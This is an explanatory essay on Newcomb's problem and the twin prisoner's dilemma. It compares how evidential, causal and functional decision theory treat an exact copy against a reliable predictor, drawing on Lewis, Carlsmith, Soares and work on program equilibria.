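# Running an Algorithm and Predicting Its Output: Does the Difference Matter to a Decision?

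## Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma and three decision theories

Decision theory studies how a rational agent should choose between acts without knowing everything that affects their outcomes. In most textbook problems, the agent is uncertain about something like the weather or a deck of cards. Philosophers have disagreed since 1969 about a smaller group of problems, in which the agent is uncertain about another party whose behaviour matches its own.

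Such a match can come about in more than one way. Suppose a sealed box contains a million dollars only if the person who filled it expected you to turn down the thousand dollars in an open box beside it. She may have made her prediction by building a working copy of you, placing it in front of the same two boxes and watching what it took. Or she may have relied on your past choices and how you tend to argue, without running anything resembling you. If both methods are right nine times in ten and the same money is at stake, should you choose differently depending on which one she used?

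### The two problems

William Newcomb, a physicist at the Livermore laboratory in California, devised the story of the boxes, which is known as Newcomb's problem. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969, and Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* introduced it to general readers a few years later. You face a transparent box holding $1,000 and an opaque box holding either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take the opaque box alone (one-boxing) or take both (two-boxing). A predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if she expected you to one-box, or left it empty if she expected you to two-box. You know all of this, including how often she is right, but not what she predicted.

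| | She predicted one-boxing | She predicted two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| You take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

The usual telling doesn't specify how the predictor makes her prediction. Readers of Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) could picture a genie, an alien intelligence, a mind-scanning supercomputer or God, and the payoff table would be the same in each case. In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (2026), the statistician Radford Neal requires that the predictor belong to the physical world and have no direct sight of the future, and that nobody can change the boxes once you start to deliberate. She must also be right with the same probability, R, about people who take one box and people who take two. Finally, nothing you know about yourself may give you reason to think that R does not apply to you. If you knew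 that the predictor was usually wrong about people like you, you could not use R in your own calculation.

The prisoner's dilemma is older than Newcomb's problem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997), Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation had two colleagues play a game of this form a hundred times in early 1950, and Albert Tucker later added the story of two prisoners whom a prosecutor questions separately. Each player cooperates or defects without knowing the other's move. With the payoffs below (yours first), defecting gets you 2 more than cooperating whatever the other player does, yet you both do better if you both cooperate than if you both defect.

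| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| You defect | 5, 0 | 2, 2 |

In the twin prisoner's dilemma, you play this game once against a psychological duplicate, either a copy of yourself or someone who reasons as you do. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses "replica" instead of "twin" because experimenters have also run the game with real twins, who cooperate more often than strangers do.) If the duplicate is exact, you will both make the same move, and each of you will get a payoff of either 3 or 2.

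The two tables have the same structure. In the dilemma, defecting adds 2 and the other player's cooperation adds 3. In Newcomb's problem, taking the transparent box adds $1,000 and a favourable prediction adds $1,000,000. Lewis (1979) went further in *Prisoners' Dilemma Is a Newcomb Problem* and held that the dilemma and Newcomb's problem are the same problem.

### Three theories

Evidential decision theory (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news, using probabilities conditional on the act. Its formula for the value of an act a is

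V(a) = Σ P(s | a) × u(a, s)

where s runs over the possible states of the world (here, the opaque box is full or it is empty), P(s | a) is the probability of the state given that you perform the act, and u is the payoff. Neal works the sum for a predictor who is right nine times in ten, so that R = 0.9:

- One-boxing: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000
- Two-boxing: 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000

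EDT therefore recommends one-boxing, and by a wide margin. The predictor could be much worse and the recommendation would stand. One-boxing has the higher value whenever

R × 1,000,000 > 1,000 + (1 − R) × 1,000,000

which rearranges to 2,000,000 × R > 1,001,000, or R > 0.5005. A predictor barely better than a coin toss is enough. Lewis gives the general form. Let r be the smaller prize divided by the larger one; EDT then favours giving up the smaller prize when the predictor's accuracy exceeds (1 + r)/2. Lewis's version does not need equal accuracy on both sides, since the accuracy in question is the average of the figure for people who one-box and the figure for people who two-box.

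The same rule applies to the dilemma, but the threshold is higher. With prizes of 2 and 3, r is 2/3 and the threshold is 5/6, or about 0.83. If your twin matches you with probability 0.9, cooperating is worth 0.9 × 3 = 2.7 and defecting is worth 0.9 × 2 + 0.1 × 5 = 2.3. At 0.8, cooperating is worth 2.4 and defecting 2.6. The same reliability can therefore be enough in one problem and too low in the other, so any comparison between a copy and a predictor has to hold the payoffs fixed as well as the reliability.

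Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor's accuracy were 0.6, and thought it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be right. Neal thinks Nozick was mistaken about this, and expects that many people would still take one box at that accuracy.

Causal decision theory (CDT) tells you to choose the act with the best expected causal effects, holding fixed whatever the act does not cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* sets out several formulas for it. David Lewis's is the simplest to use here:

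U(a) = Σ P(K) × u(K & a)

Each K is what Lewis called a dependency hypothesis, a full statement of how the things you care about do and do not depend causally on what you do now. Newcomb's problem has two, "the box is full whichever way I choose" and "the box is empty whichever way I choose". Unlike EDT, CDT does not condition P(K) on the act. An earlier proposal, which Robert Stalnaker sent to Lewis in a 1972 letter, reaches the same result differently. It uses two probabilities: that the predictor would have foreseen one-boxing if you were to take one box, and that she would have foreseen one-boxing if you were to take two. These are equal because your act does not cause her prediction.

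If p is your probability that the box is full, one-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 and two-boxing is worth p × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Two-boxing is worth $1,000 more for every value of p, and R does not affect the comparison. This is the dominance argument, which works because the lower row of the table pays $1,000 more in each column. It also applies to the twin prisoner's dilemma, where defecting is better by 2 in each column, however closely the twin resembles you.

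Dominance reasoning can go wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether she is going to pass or fail, so she should not study. Her reasoning is wrong because studying changes her chance of passing. Everyone agrees that dominance needs some kind of independence between the act and the state, but CDT and EDT disagree about which kind. CDT requires only causal independence, which holds in Newcomb's problem because the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty. EDT also requires the state to be probabilistically independent of the act, and it isn't when the predictor is good.

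Defenders of CDT accept that one-boxers usually leave with more money. They usually reply that the problem is unusual and rewards irrationality. Philosophers remain split, with 39.0% choosing two boxes and 31.2% choosing one in a 2020 survey.

The third theory is much younger. Functional decision theory (FDT) tells you to choose as if you were setting the output of your decision function wherever that function is computed. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, gave it a long exposition, and Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, presented it in the *Journal of Philosophy* as a rival to the two established theories. Its formula is easiest to read next to a second way of writing CDT:

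CDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(Act = a), x]

FDT: choose the a that maximises E[V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)]

Here E is the expected value, V is the payoff and x is what you have observed. The "do" operator, from Judea Pearl's work on causal graphs, sets one variable to a chosen value, recalculates everything downstream of it and leaves the rest unchanged. In CDT the variable is your physical act, and the prediction is not downstream of it. In FDT the variable is the output of the decision procedure, given x, your beliefs P and a graph G that must record both logical and causal dependence.

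If the prediction lies downstream of the procedure's output (Yudkowsky and Soares call the link subjunctive dependence), setting the output to "one box" makes the opaque box full with probability 0.9, and setting it to "two boxes" makes it full with probability 0.1. FDT then gives the same expected payoffs as EDT, $900,000 for one-boxing and $101,000 for two-boxing. If the prediction does not lie downstream, the chance that the box is full is the same whatever the output, and FDT recommends two-boxing, as CDT does. Which case applies depends on the graph, and therefore on how the predictor works, rather than on the formula.

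In the prisoner's dilemma against an exact twin, EDT and FDT both recommend cooperating, which gives each player a payoff of 3. CDT recommends defecting, and if both players follow it, they get 2 each.

### Where a match can come from

The predictor's method matters in the EDT formula only through the probabilities, and at first it seems not to matter in the CDT formula at all. Checking this requires being specific about the methods, starting with the difference between running a procedure and predicting it. Running a procedure means carrying out its steps on an input, as the agent, a copy or a full simulation does. Predicting a procedure means arriving at its output by any method, and running it is one such method.

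In a program game, each player submits a program that can read the other player's code before it acts. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) describes several programs for playing the prisoner's dilemma, and these provide clear examples of three of the four ways a match can arise.

If the other party is an exact copy of you, it carries out the same steps as you on the same input, and nobody needs to forecast anything. The program CliqueBot relies on this. It cooperates if the other program is identical to itself and defects otherwise, so two CliqueBots cooperate.

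In a simulation, the predictor runs your procedure, or a detailed model of it, and reads off the result. Lewis regarded this as the prime example of a predictive process. You make a replica of the agent, put it in a replica of the predicament, and see what it does. The replica could be made of flesh and blood, bits in a computer or beads on an abacus, and even a poor one may have some predictive power. A program called εGroundedFairBot predicts in this way. With a small probability ε it cooperates without simulating anything. Otherwise it simulates its opponent, and cooperates if and only if the opponent cooperates in the simulation. Without the ε, two such programs would simulate each other forever. With it, each level of simulation has a chance ε of being the last (so if ε is 0.05, the chain runs to twenty levels on average), and cooperation at the last level leads to cooperation at every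 level above it.

**Reasoning about the procedure.** The predictor works out what your procedure will do from facts about it, without running it. For example, you can tell that a program that adds up a million even numbers will return an even number without adding any of them yourself. Similarly, the Löbian FairBot cooperates, roughly, if and only if it can prove that its opponent cooperates. Human predictors presumably do this more loosely when they ask themselves how a friend would think through a problem.

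**A correlated trait.** The predictor uses a feature that tends to go with the choice, without modelling your reasoning. Neal imagines one who sorts people by whether they were born in North America, have taken a philosophy course, are under 180 cm tall and have a brain volume above 1,300 cubic centimetres. Some of these may affect how a person chooses. Height probably has little direct effect, but it could still improve the forecast, for example by indicating the person's sex. A method like this will not be right 99% of the time, but EDT recommends one-boxing at any accuracy above 50.05%.

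Some of the boundaries between these methods are blurry. A simulation that leaves out enough detail starts to resemble reasoning from a rough model, and Yudkowsky and Soares group mental models, notes on scratch paper and computer simulations together as ways for a predictor to represent an agent. Prediction from traits is more distinct, because no step in the predictor's method has to correspond to a step in your deliberation.

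### Functions and algorithms

To say that another party "does the same thing as you" can mean that it computes the same function or that it runs the same algorithm. A function pairs inputs with outputs, and an algorithm is a series of steps for getting from an input to its output. For example, one function assigns to each whole number n the sum of the numbers from 1 to n. For n = 100, one algorithm performs ninety-nine additions, while another multiplies 100 by 101 and halves the result. Both give 5,050, and they agree for every other n, so someone who saw only the inputs and outputs could not tell which algorithm produced them.

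Programs can be distinguished even more finely by their text. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) points out that the cooperation of IsMeBot, a program that works like CliqueBot, is fragile. If a comment, which the computer ignores, is added to the code of one of the two players, the original will defect against the altered copy. This happens because IsMeBot compares texts, and the comment changes the text without changing the steps in any way that matters to the game.

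An exact copy of you shares your algorithm, and therefore your function. A faithful simulation may run the same algorithm in a very different medium, and a predictor who reasons about you may reach the right output by steps quite unlike yours. Yudkowsky and Soares compare an agent and an accurate model of it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, which may differ in design but will both give 7,336 for 6,288 + 1,048. FDT's rule refers only to the function, so swapping one algorithm for another with the same output for every input should not, on the face of it, change what the theory recommends.

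## The argument that a copy and a predictor pose the same problem

The case for treating a copy and a predictor alike goes back to a 1979 paper by Lewis. Other writers had already noticed that the prisoner's dilemma and Newcomb's problem are related, since both involve a disputed appeal to dominance. Lewis went further, arguing that a prisoner's dilemma is two Newcomb problems side by side, one for each prisoner, and that anyone who holds a view about what is rational in one problem is committed to the same view in the other.

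### From the prisoners to the boxes

Lewis begins by changing the stakes. Two prisoners sit in separate rooms, each within reach of a transparent box that holds $1,000. A prisoner may take the thousand or leave it. Leaving it earns that prisoner nothing, but it puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box for the other one. Your own winnings are then:

| | The other prisoner leaves her $1,000 | The other prisoner takes her $1,000 |
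|---|---|---|
| You leave your $1,000 | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take your $1,000 | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

This is still a prisoner's dilemma, because taking the thousand pays $1,000 more whatever the other prisoner does, yet both prisoners do better if both leave it than if both take it. The payoffs are also the same as in Newcomb's problem, with the other prisoner's two possible choices replacing the two possible predictions.

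Two problems with matching tables can still differ, because which column you are in might depend on your choice in one problem but not in the other. Lewis therefore also compares how you come to get the million. In both problems, nothing you do now affects whether you get it. The one apparent difference is that a prisoner gets her million if and only if the other prisoner leaves the thousand, while in Newcomb's problem you get yours if and only if the predictor expects you to leave the thousand. Lewis tries to show that this difference is superficial by removing from the idea of prediction everything the problem does not need.

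Lewis first argues that the prediction need not come before your choice. The usual story puts it first, which makes the problem more dramatic, but scientists also credit a new theory with predicting observations that were recorded before anyone proposed it. The problem requires that your choice have no effect on the prediction. Predicting in advance is a good way to ensure this, but the predictor could also work while you choose, or afterwards, as long as your choice cannot influence her. Nozick had said the same in 1969, and Lewis had not seen anyone dispute it. The point matters for the comparison because a twin need not choose before you do.

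The problem requires only what Lewis calls a "potentially predictive process", one whose result could justify somebody in predicting that you will leave the thousand, and a rule that makes your million depend on that result. It does not require a predictor with beliefs about you. Your decision would be the same if a computer ran the process and signalled a second machine to deposit the million, or if people filled the box according to the result without thinking of it as a forecast.

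A replica of you in a replica of your situation carries out such a process just by choosing, even if nobody is watching. The easiest replica to find is another person in the same position, such as the other prisoner. She may be a poor replica, but Lewis does not require a good one. If she is the replica, we return to Lewis's original condition that you get your million if and only if she leaves her thousand.

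In Newcomb's problem, whether you get the million depends on some predictive process. The prisoner's dilemma is the special case in which that process is another person's choice. Lewis sets aside methods other than simulation ("if such there be") before he reaches the prisoner, but they satisfy the general condition as well as a replica does. A forecaster who has never run anything like you is therefore in the same class as an exact copy.

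This does not prove that a rational agent must treat every member of the class alike. For that, Lewis also needs the premise that nothing about the process matters except how reliable it is and whether your choice affects it. He does not argue for this premise separately, but it holds under both conceptions of rationality he was considering, the evidential and the causal.

### How EDT and CDT each reach "no difference"

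Under EDT, all that matters about the other party is how probable a match is given each of your acts. EDT recommends cooperating in the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2 if the probability of a match is above 5/6, and one-boxing in Newcomb's problem if it is above 0.5005. Each threshold is the loss from cooperating or one-boxing if there is no match, divided by the sum of that loss and the gain if there is a match. In the dilemma, the loss is 5 and the gain is 1.

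The calculation uses only the payoffs, so these two figures don't show that a twin has to meet a higher standard than a predictor. If a predictor played the other side of the small dilemma, then under EDT you should cooperate with her only if she would be right more than five times in six. A twin in Lewis's version of the dilemma would only have to match you slightly more than half the time.

Other published versions of the two problems confirm this. Badici (2023), in *Prisoner's Dilemma and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a dilemma in which each prisoner gets one year if neither confesses and nine if both do, while a lone confessor goes free and the other prisoner gets ten. Badici also gives a Newcomb problem with only $1,100 at stake in the opaque box. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* has a dilemma with sentences of one year each, five years each, and zero against eight.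 The same calculation gives a threshold for each of them:

| Problem | Gain from cooperating or one-boxing if there is a match | Loss if there is no match | EDT's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, or Lewis's dilemma | $999,000 | $1,001,000 | 0.5005 |
| Dilemma with sentences of 0, 1, 9 and 10 years | 8 years | 10 years | 0.556 |
| Dilemma with sentences of 0, 1, 5 and 8 years | 4 years | 8 years | 0.667 |
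| Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2 | 1 | 5 | 0.833 |
| Newcomb's problem with $1,100 in the opaque box | $100 | $2,100 | 0.9545 |

The lowest and highest thresholds both occur in Newcomb problems. In the textbook's dilemma, EDT recommends staying silent if your partner is 80% likely to choose as you do, because the expected sentence is 2.4 years, compared with 4 for confessing. In the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, EDT recommends defecting at the same 80% likelihood.

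Under EDT, it also doesn't matter why the two parties are alike. Lewis points out that prisoners may decide alike because both are rational, or because both are prone to the same kinds of irrationality. In either case, your act could be equally good evidence about what the other will do.

CDT treats your twin and the predictor alike. Your choice causes neither your twin's act nor the prediction, so CDT gives no weight to how well either one matches your choice. In the predictor's case, this assumes you know that you are the person with the boxes and not a simulation she is running.

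According to CDT, one-boxing is a mistake even if the predictor is 100% reliable. A one-boxer is then certain to get the million, but, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues on CDT's behalf, she would still have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* supports this with a story about a friend who helped to prepare the boxes, knows what is in them, and has agreed to signal which choice would leave you better off. She will signal "both" whether the opaque box is empty or full. You know her advice without looking, so you may as well follow it. The same reasoning applies to the dilemma, since a friend who had watched your twin choose would advise you to defect whatever she had seen.

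EDT and CDT therefore give opposite advice, but each gives the same advice whether you face a copy or an equally reliable predictor. Lewis said that people who would leave the thousand in both problems hold "one opinion in two guises", as do people who would take it in both. He would take it in both, however alike the two prisoners were and however certain they were of deciding alike. Neither theory supports cooperating with your copy but two-boxing against an equally reliable predictor.

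### Is every such dilemma a Newcomb problem?

Howard Sobel replied in 1985 that only some prisoner's dilemmas are Newcomb problems. As Badici reports the argument, Sobel considers cases in which you are nearly certain that the other player will do what you do, and points out that you might be certain of this for reasons that have nothing to do with each other.

Suppose you know your own habits and have heard about the other player's, so you are 98% sure that you will cooperate and 99% sure that she will. You have no reason to think the two of you are alike in any other way. You should then be about 97% sure that your choices will match (0.98 × 0.99 + 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.9704). But if you defect, she is still 99% likely to cooperate, so your choices will almost certainly differ. You learn nothing about her choice from your own, so EDT recommends defecting, as CDT does, and the conflict between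 them that makes Newcomb's problem interesting doesn't arise.

Badici accepts that there are such cases but denies that they count against Lewis. On Badici's account, the other player is a good replica because she reasons as you do, whereas Sobel's player is merely likely to reach the same decision. Another answer to Sobel doesn't depend on how the player reasons. On Lewis's averaged measure of reliability, she does no better than a coin toss, because the probability of a match is 0.01 if you defect and 0.99 if you cooperate. Lewis had also said that a dilemma below the threshold, where everyone agrees on taking the thousand, could still count as a version of Newcomb's problem, though not a puzzling one.

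Sobel's cases are useful for a different reason. They show what "equally reliable" has to mean when comparing a copy with a predictor. In a population where 97% of people one-box, a predictor who guessed "one box" for everybody would be right 97% of the time. Her record would give you no reason to one-box, because she would have filled the box for you whatever you chose. The comparison is fair only if the copy and the predictor are equally likely to match your choice given each act, not just overall.

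José Luis Bermúdez argued in 2013 that the knowledge required to turn a prisoner's dilemma into a Newcomb problem also stops it from being a prisoner's dilemma. For the other prisoner's choice to count as a prediction, he thought, each prisoner must be highly confident that the other is similar enough to serve as a simulation of her. But a prisoner with that much confidence can't take seriously the two outcomes in which they choose differently. That leaves her with only two of the four outcomes, so she no longer believes that she is in a prisoner's dilemma.

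Badici replies that Lewis never needed so much confidence. Lewis's general condition is only that your million depends on some predictive process, which can be quite unreliable. At Lewis's stakes, EDT and CDT disagree even when the other prisoner is only 60% likely to match you, which leaves a mismatch a serious possibility. Céspedes (2013), in *There are replicas and replicas*, also judged Bermúdez's argument unsound and defended Lewis's original position.

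This reply leaves open whether Bermúdez is right about near-perfect twins. If he is, the same must hold for near-perfect predictors. A person who is certain that the predictor is right cannot take seriously the outcomes that pay $1,001,000 and $0, so Newcomb's problem also has only two outcomes left. The objection concerns how to classify a decision problem in which a match is nearly certain, and it gives no reason to choose differently against a copy than against a predictor.

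### The twin is choosing too

A twin has something to gain or lose and decides at the same time as you, while a predictor is usually more like part of the environment. Bermúdez developed this contrast in later papers by distinguishing parametric from strategic choice. In a parametric choice, only your own act varies and the environment fixes the rest, while in a strategic choice, the best act for each party depends on what the other does. He argued that the predictor is not a player in a game because she effectively knows what you will choose, doesn't really choose anything herself, and has no preferences over the outcomes.

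Woodward (2006), in *Why Prisoners' Dilemma is Not a Newcomb Problem*, had made a similar point about preferences. Both prisoners are self-interested and can benefit from cooperating, but it is unclear what would count as benefiting the predictor. Woodward's best guess is that the predictor wants you to get something, but not everything.

Badici thinks the contrast is overdrawn, because a reliable predictor need not know what you will do, could have predicted otherwise, and presumably prefers being right to being wrong. Sobel (1991), in *Some versions of Newcomb's problem are prisoners' dilemmas*, takes a middle position. Some versions are prisoners' dilemmas for both parties because the predictor, like you, prefers a correctly predicted choice of one box to a correctly predicted choice of two. Other versions aren't, because the predictor's preferences are different.

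Bermúdez and Woodward seem to have found a real difference between the two stories, but it is less clear why that difference should affect your choice. In an ordinary game, you need the other party's preferences to help work out what she will do. Here the problem already specifies the probability that she will match you, so a self-interested player has no further use for her preferences.

The twin's payoffs do matter if you care about her. In the dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 5 and 2, suppose you value the twin's winnings as much as your own and add the two together. Mutual cooperation is then worth 6 to you, mutual defection 4, and either mixed outcome 5. Cooperating is now better by 1 whatever the twin does, so CDT recommends it. Someone who feels that it would be wrong to defect against a copy, but not wrong to take a predictor's second box, may simply be responding to different payoffs.

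Woodward also objects to Lewis's claim that Newcomb problems are common in real life because prisoner's dilemmas are. The dilemmas people face, such as whether to raise a trade barrier or overgraze a shared pasture, tend to recur with the same partners. This is a fair objection, because when the game repeats, your move today can affect what your partner does tomorrow, which violates Lewis's requirement that you have no influence over whether you get your million. But the objection doesn't affect the comparison between a copy and a predictor in a single round.

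### Deterministic twins

Lewis mostly had in mind people who are somewhat alike, but the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example in which they are identical. You are a deterministic AI system that wants money for itself and does not care about its copies. The authorities make a perfect copy of you, move it far away, and expose both of you in simulation to the same inputs: a room, a whiteboard and some markers. Each of you can either send the other a million dollars or keep a thousand. If the copy is far enough away, even light could not carry news of your choice there in time to affect what the copy does, so CDT recommends keeping the thousand.

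Carlsmith thinks keeping the thousand would be crazy. Anything you write on your whiteboard will also appear on your copy's. You couldn't make the two boards differ even if somebody offered you ten million dollars, because your copy would try every trick you tried at the same moment. Similarly, you will either both send the million or both keep the thousand, and you do better if you both send it. Carlsmith concludes from the case that CDT is wrong.

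He would also one-box in Newcomb's problem, but he is less insistent that this is the only rational choice. He is most tempted to two-box when he imagines that the predictor was his great-grandfather, who was right about 80% of the time and died long ago, leaving the boxes in the attic. Other people seem to react similarly. *Rational Agents Cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post on the forum LessWrong, remarks that people tend to find cooperating more intuitive when the other player is an atom-by-atom replica of them.

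There may be a good reason for this reaction, or the copy may just be easier to picture. The deterministic twin and the great-grandfather differ in several ways. The twin is certain to match you and the great-grandfather is not, and this difference in reliability would change what EDT recommends at some stakes. The great-grandfather has also finished his part, while we naturally picture the twin as still deciding. Carlsmith considers a case in which a light tells you that your copy has already chosen. He says some people then start to reason that the copy's choice is out of their hands and that they might as well defect. (Your copy did not see the light, however, so the two of you may no longer match so well.) Insofar as people change their minds merely because the copy went first, they are reacting to the order of events, which is one of the features that Lewis argued was inessential.

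Repeated trials can also make the predictor more vivid. In a story by Leslie (1991), the narrator has faced the boxes twenty thousand times, deciding at the last moment and often as randomly as possible. Each time, the opaque box has contained a message from a Professor Laplace, who had correctly predicted the choice. After so many correct predictions, it is hard to see the professor as less closely tied to your choice than a copy would be. Carlsmith imagines practising with play money until it feels as if you can decide what is in the box. Leslie's narrator, however, finds that the grounds for taking both boxes could seem as strong as ever. A vivid example can make a predictor seem more like a copy, but it does not settle the disagreement between EDT and CDT about either of them.

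The best candidate for a real reason to treat a copy and a predictor differently is that a copy's match is more robust. It holds however you choose, even if you shut your eyes, spin round and press the first button you see. A predictor's track record may only cover people who choose in more normal ways, so if you are doing something unusual, you may reasonably wonder whether it applies to you. Carlsmith acknowledges that the feeling of control is strongest when the match would survive any method of choosing, and that it weakens as the match depends on more conditions. But this difference in robustness is a reason to assign the predictor a lower probability of matching you. If you already know that she is as reliable as the copy about the choice you are actually making, with real money at stake, it gives you no further reason to treat the two cases differently.

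Nate Soares regards the copy of a whole mind as an "intuition-pump", a thought experiment that helps draw out a reaction. In comments he sent to Carlsmith and later published as *Notes on "Can You Control the Past"*, he asks Carlsmith to imagine a predictor called Omicron, who can't tell what you would draw on a whiteboard but can easily tell whether you would one-box. A perfect copy would match your drawings better than Omicron could, which makes Carlsmith's example so striking, but Newcomb's problem doesn't involve matching drawings.

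Most of the copy's extra persuasiveness therefore seems to come from vividness, unequal reliability and perhaps sympathy. Adjusting for these doesn't change the fact that your copy works through the same decision as you do. That fact has no weight of its own in EDT or CDT. Soares thinks it is the reason to cooperate, but he doesn't think it sets copies apart from all predictors. In his view, Omicron reproduces the relevant part of you whenever she reasons accurately about what your decision procedure will choose.

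## Functional decision theory: what counts is computing the same function

Soares's view that an accurate predictor reproduces the relevant part of you comes from functional decision theory (FDT). EDT and CDT treat a copy and an equally reliable predictor alike because how the match comes about doesn't matter in either theory. It does matter in FDT, which still groups copies with most good predictors but excludes predictors whose forecasts have nothing to do with how you decide.

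### Two calculators and a scribe

By Yudkowsky and Soares's definition, the behaviour of two physical systems subjunctively depends on a function when both systems compute it. Suppose two calculators are working out 6,288 + 1,048. If you see 7,336 on one, you can be fairly sure that the other will show it too, even though neither affects the other. You can't be certain, because you may have misread the display or a cosmic ray may have disturbed the circuit.

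Yudkowsky and Soares don't think the calculators need a shared history to agree. People who had learned the same arithmetic built both machines, but the displays would still agree if one calculator were on the far side of the universe, built by aliens who had discovered arithmetic for themselves.

They add two examples to show how subjunctive dependence relates to causation and correlation. In the first, a scribe in Paris watches a calculator and writes down the result. What she writes depends on the calculator both causally and subjunctively, because she would have written a different number if the calculator had shown one. She does no arithmetic herself, though, so she fits the definition only if we read it generously. In the second, the calculator in Paris is pink and, by coincidence, so is one in Tokyo. Neither colour depends on the other, because the calculator in Tokyo would still be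 pink if the scribe had bought a green one.

### One node with two arrows

Levinstein and Soares sum up the FDT rule as "Intervene on your algorithm, not on your action." The difference is easiest to see in the graphs that CDT and FDT use for Newcomb's problem.

In the CDT graph, the agent's predisposition has arrows to her act and to the prediction. The prediction has an arrow to the opaque box, and the act and the box both have arrows to her winnings. No arrow leads from the act back to the predisposition, so setting the act doesn't change the prediction.

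The FDT graph has almost the same shape, but its top node stands for the output of the agent's decision function, which she sets. The change then passes down both arrows, to the act and the prediction. With the 99% accurate predictor that Yudkowsky and Soares use, the output "one box" is worth $990,000 and the output "two boxes" $11,000.

An FDT agent can follow this reasoning in advance, so she is almost certain that she will one-box and 99% sure that the box is full. Yudkowsky and Soares answer that she still leaves the extra thousand because she can't imagine taking both boxes without also imagining her decision function giving the other output. A predictor who is good at working out that function would then probably have left the box empty. She can reason this way without believing that her choice sends a signal back in time.

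### Four cases with the same stakes

Four cases that each set $1,000 against $1,000,000 can test how FDT treats copies and predictors. If the match is 99% reliable in each, the cases differ mainly in what produces the match.

The first is the twin prisoner's dilemma with Lewis's payoffs. You and your twin compute the same function, so the function's output has arrows to both your act and hers. If she always chooses as you do, cooperating is worth $1,000,000 and defecting $1,000. If some fault makes her choice differ from yours 1% of the time, the values are $990,000 and $11,000, the same as in Newcomb's problem.

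If the predictor simulates you, the output has one arrow to your act and another to the simulation's act, which determines what she puts in the box. If the simulation is right 99% of the time, the expected values are again $990,000 for giving up the thousand and $11,000 for taking it. FDT therefore recommends giving it up in both cases, for the same reason.

Levinstein and Soares don't require the predictor to run anything. In one of their examples, Death tells you in Damascus that he is coming for you tomorrow. You can stay or flee to Aleppo, and Death will go to whichever city his appointment book lists for you. He may know nothing about how you think. But they argue that if you regard the book as a reliable guide to where you will be, you should think its entry depends on what your decision procedure does.

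Reliability alone isn't enough, however. Levinstein and Soares also describe a predictor who looks only at eye colour. Suppose 99% of blue-eyed people take both boxes, so the predictor expects every blue-eyed person to do so and is usually right. A blue-eyed FDT agent who knows this will see that the prediction doesn't depend on her decision, and will take both boxes. If the agent had been going to choose otherwise, the appointment book would have had a different entry, but the eye-colour predictor would have made the same forecast.

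Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit, is harder to classify. You are dying in the desert when a driver offers to take you to the city if you will withdraw $1,000 there and give it to her. She can't make you pay once you arrive, but she can detect lies with 99% accuracy. Being left behind would be as bad for you as losing $1,000,000. After she has driven you to the city, should you pay?

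According to Yudkowsky and Soares, both CDT and EDT imply that you should not pay. You are already safe, so paying would neither cause your rescue nor give you further evidence of it. If you can foresee that you will reason this way, you can't honestly promise to pay, and the driver will probably leave you in the desert.

FDT treats your arrival in the city differently. You choose the output of your decision function for the input "I am in the city", and both the driver's earlier judgement and your payment depend on that output. If the output is "pay", your expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990. If it is "refuse", your expected loss is 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. So you pay, even though you can see that you have been rescued.

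Commenters on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post defending FDT, disagreed about whether the arrow to the driver is justified if she only reads your face. One argued that a person who reads facial expressions isn't running your algorithm, however good her predictions are, so FDT wouldn't tell you to pay. Another replied that a human is probably a good predictor of another human who is trying to follow FDT. The first commenter later became less sure, because your belief about whether you will pay may itself be a consequence of your decision procedure's output.

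That last thought seems right, and the scribe in Paris helps explain why. If you know yourself well, you have already worked out what you would do in the city, and the result shows on your face. The driver only has to read it, as the scribe reads the calculator. But if she goes by how often people blink, and your blinking has nothing to do with whether you would pay, she is no different from the eye-colour predictor. You can't tell from her 99% record which kind of driver she is.

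The first reader also suggested that an FDT agent would spend $50 to implant a temporary false belief that it would pay. If this were possible, the agent's face would no longer indicate what its procedure would do in the city, and FDT would give it no reason to pay on arrival.

The last of the four cases is the smoking lesion, which is best known as an objection to EDT. In an imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion makes people love smoking and gives 99% of those who have it fatal lung cancer. Only 1% of people without the lesion get this cancer. Smoking is worth $1,000 to you and avoiding cancer is worth $1,000,000.

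In the smoking lesion problem, CDT can reuse its graph for Newcomb's problem by replacing the predisposition with the lesion and the prediction with cancer. FDT needs a different graph, because the output of your decision function has an arrow to whether you smoke but none to whether you get cancer. A tumour's growth doesn't involve working out what you will choose. Setting the output to "smoke" therefore leaves your chance of cancer unchanged, and FDT recommends smoking.

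The lesion changes what you want, so it also changes which decision function you are running. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore include two functions in the graph, one for people with the lesion and one for people without it. The lesion determines which function controls your act, but neither function's output affects whether you have the lesion. They find the problem contrived because it requires you not to know your own desires, and they recommend that philosophers abandon it.

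Yudkowsky and Soares argue, without assuming FDT, that a predictor differs from a lesion. Suppose you offer a CDT agent two binding contracts. One commits her to one-boxing and takes effect before the predictor makes a prediction. The other commits her not to smoke and takes effect before the cancer spreads. She will sign the first, because it makes the million more likely, and refuse the second, because it doesn't improve her chance of survival.

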